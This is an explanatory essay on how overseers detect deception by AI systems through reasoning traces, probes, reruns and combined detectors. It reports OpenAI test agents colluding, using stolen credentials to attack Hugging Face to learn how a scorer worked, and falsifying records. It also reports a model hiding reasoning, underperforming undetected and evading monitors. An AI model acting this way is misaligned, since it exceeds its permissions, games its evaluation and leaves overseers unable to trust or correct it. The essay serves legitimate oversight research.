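Overseers with thousands of conversations to check will often use language models to read them. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* tested how well such models judge evasive answers, using cross-examinations from the O. J. Simpson, Enron and West Memphis Three trials. In one exchange, a prosecutor asks an expert witness how many courts have refused to accept him as an expert. He replies that in one case a court rejected a line of testimony that depended on his. The answer damages him, but he words it to limit the harm.

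Three annotators labelled about 800 turns. They judged whether each answer helped or hurt the witness's side, whether it was relevant, clear and believable, and whether it contradicted anything the witness had said before. The researchers turned these labels into three measures:

- Benefit at Turn (BAT) is what the witness gains from an answer. A helpful answer scores 1 and a neutral one 0.5.
- Penalty at Turn (PAT) is what he loses. A damaging answer scores 1 and a failure to address the question 0.5.
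- Normalized Relative Benefit at Turn (NRBAT) compares the running totals of the two after putting them on the same scale.

Evasiveness adds a penalty when the witness's answer is helpful, because it makes him less credible, but gives him some benefit when the answer is damaging. A contradiction adds a penalty that grows with the benefits he has built up.

The researchers then gave the same task to a dozen models or model versions. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The first three rows are correlations and the others measure agreement on labels, so figures can be compared only within a row.

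| Judgement | Between annotators | Between models and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| BAT | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| PAT | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| NRBAT | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Whether the answer helps or hurts | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Whether it is relevant | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Whether it is clear | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Whether it is believable | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models were good at spotting when an answer broke a maxim, although most answers broke none, which made agreement easier. They were bad at working out what the witness gained from an answer. A reader with the same weakness might notice that the driver's remark about taking care of things is oddly irrelevant but not see what he stands to gain from it.

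Larger models did better, but versions that reasoned at length were worse at judging penalties. In one case, a model first judged the expert's admission damaging, then went back and forth and finally called it helpful because he had limited the harm. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores also measure how models judge other people's evasions, which is a different skill from producing their own.

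### What an inspector can examine

Besides the message itself, an inspector of an AI system can use three kinds of evidence:

- A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a system writes while working on a task. It may contain a plan to mislead, but it may also be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what produced the answer.
- A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to separate true statements from false ones. It can find a pattern that accompanies deception without showing that the pattern caused it.
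- In a rerun, the inspector returns the system to the same starting point, changes one circumstance and compares the results.

Investigators can rerun an AI system with one condition changed and no memory of earlier runs, which they can't do with the driver at the roadside. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a poor investment in 60 of 100 runs when it earns a commission on the product, and in 10 of 100 when it doesn't. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so the commission affects the advice. If the commission never improves the advice, it accounts for 50 of the 60 poor recommendations. An investor who received one of those 60 could be about 83 per cent sure that the commission caused it, but Peet thinks this kind of statistical evidence cannot justify blame in a particular case. Reruns can also mislead if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Shi and colleagues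 report that some leading models do.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, looked for where in its reasoning a model becomes committed to deceiving. They placed four models in five situations that reward deception, including a card game, a used-car sale and a job negotiation, without telling the models to deceive. They cut off a reasoning trace after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it ended up deceiving. They called a sentence a commitment juncture if adding it to the trace raised this rate by over 30 percentage points.

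They found such a sentence in 58 per cent of the deceptive traces from one model but only 16 per cent from another, and on average it came a little over halfway through or later. A majority of human judges predicted deception for 26 per cent of the excerpts that stopped just before this sentence, and for 79 per cent of those that included it. For three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no such sentence, so an inspector looking for a single moment of decision will often not find one.

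Merrill and Srivastava also looked for causes inside the models. They altered the activity of fewer than 10 per cent of the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. This made deceptive commitment less likely, even in situations they had not used to choose the heads. Lists of revealing words, by contrast, transferred poorly between situations. The experiment also gives stronger evidence of a cause than a probe does, because changing the heads' activity changed the behaviour.

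But their labels do not fully rule out honest mistakes. In a maze task, for example, a model that earns money for each instruction counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that is not on a shortest route, even if it misread the maze. The heads could therefore partly control how carefully a model works or how strongly it responds to payment, as well as whether it deceives.

### Motive in the Hugging Face attack

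In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

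METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different motive. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags but, according to their reasoning, they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting a flag the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

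The actions alone would have fitted the theory of stolen answers at least as well. The reasoning also counts against the excuse that the agents misunderstood their limits, since METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. They expected it to help the group find ways to cheat, and they tended to help one another. A milder explanation is possible for some of them, because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases and they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions.

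The reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not try to disguise it. At least 20 per cent were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, though anyone with the full transcript could read that too. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one wrote. METR does not know why the agents assumed that their reasoning was not necessarily logged. If they had expected an overseer to read it, they might have written something else, and their reasoning would be weaker evidence of motive.

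METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these reviewers were often unreliable. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change. When reviewers accept such excuses, inspection removes less of an agent's deniability.

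METR also could not rerun the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR could therefore read what the agents wrote about the scorer but could not test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nobody would check how they got their flags.

Motive matters even to an overseer who has no interest in blame. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July, after agents gained administrator access to an internal software repository, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were again communicating without permission. OpenAI did not need to know what the agents were after to pause the evaluations. But METR traces much of the cheating to tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and these tasks were still in the test when it resumed.

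### When reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Reasoning traces may become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

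OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

The last figure is hard to interpret if the monitors that raise the flags depend on the model's reasoning. For example, monitors that caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's would raise half as many flags for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real, but a count of flags cannot establish it without an estimate of how many cases the monitors miss. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models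 beyond reading their reasoning.

### What two detectors add

Suppose that 1 per cent of an AI system's messages are deceptive, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. Among 10,000 messages, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive messages and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 48 per cent of flagged messages are deceptive. That is enough for an overseer who acts whenever the probability of deception exceeds 10 per cent, but it does not establish whether the system was being deceptive in any particular flagged message.

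Suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks the flagged messages. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags 81 of the 90 deceptive messages and about one of the 99 honest ones, so about 99 per cent of the messages that both detectors flag are deceptive.

The result depends heavily on how independent the two detectors are. A reasoning monitor and a probe could both wrongly flag an honest message about fraud, or a story in which a character lies. Researchers may also have trained both on the same examples. The table shows what happens if the second detector repeats more of the first one's false alarms but still catches 90 per cent of the deceptive messages that the first one flagged.

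| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that a message flagged by both is deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 62% |

Detectors can also miss the same cases. If a model leaves incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, two monitors that read the reasoning will both fail. Rerunning the model with a different incentive is more likely to produce different errors, because it tests what the system does rather than what it writes. Deception may also be much rarer than in this example. If only one message in 10,000 is deceptive, a message flagged by one detector has about a 1 per cent chance of being deceptive, and one flagged by two independent detectors has only a 45 per cent chance.

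### Whether inspection ends deniability

Fricker argued that nobody can refute a speaker's lies about his private intentions. This is much less true of a system whose developers can read its reasoning, alter its internal activity and run it again. The system's hint may be as vague as the driver's, but an overseer can judge it by more than its wording and setting. If he finds a plan to mislead in the reasoning trace, and the hint disappears when he removes the incentive, he may know enough to reject the innocent explanation. The system would then lack epistemic deniability, however carefully the hint was worded. Social norms are unlikely to protect it either, since nobody thinks it rude for an engineer to ask what a program was doing.

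The opposing view is that an internal record needs interpretation just as a remark does. A sentence about faking a log could be part of a plan or of a list of options the system later rejected. A pattern of internal activity that accompanies deception might represent a fictional character's lies or an interest in a payoff. Someone defending the system can accept that the record is genuine but dispute what it shows. Inspection would then have shifted the argument from what the system meant by its remark to what its internal state means.

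The new question is easier to test. Merrill and Srivastava could change the activity of selected attention heads and measure how often the model deceived, but an officer cannot remove the driver's wish to bribe him and see whether the driver still makes the remark. Repeated tests of this kind can rule out many innocent explanations. They establish what caused the behaviour, which is usually what an overseer needs to stop or correct it. They cannot settle Shkolnikov's objection that a deceptive mechanism may not amount to a deceptive agent, because people who agree on all the causes can still disagree about what counts as an intention.

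The company that runs an AI system may also gain deniability. A developer who alone holds the evidence can call a misleading message an error, and outsiders may be unable to show otherwise. METR gave OpenAI more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty in their original wording and had it paraphrase others. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the evidence. METR has called for independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations of serious incidents.
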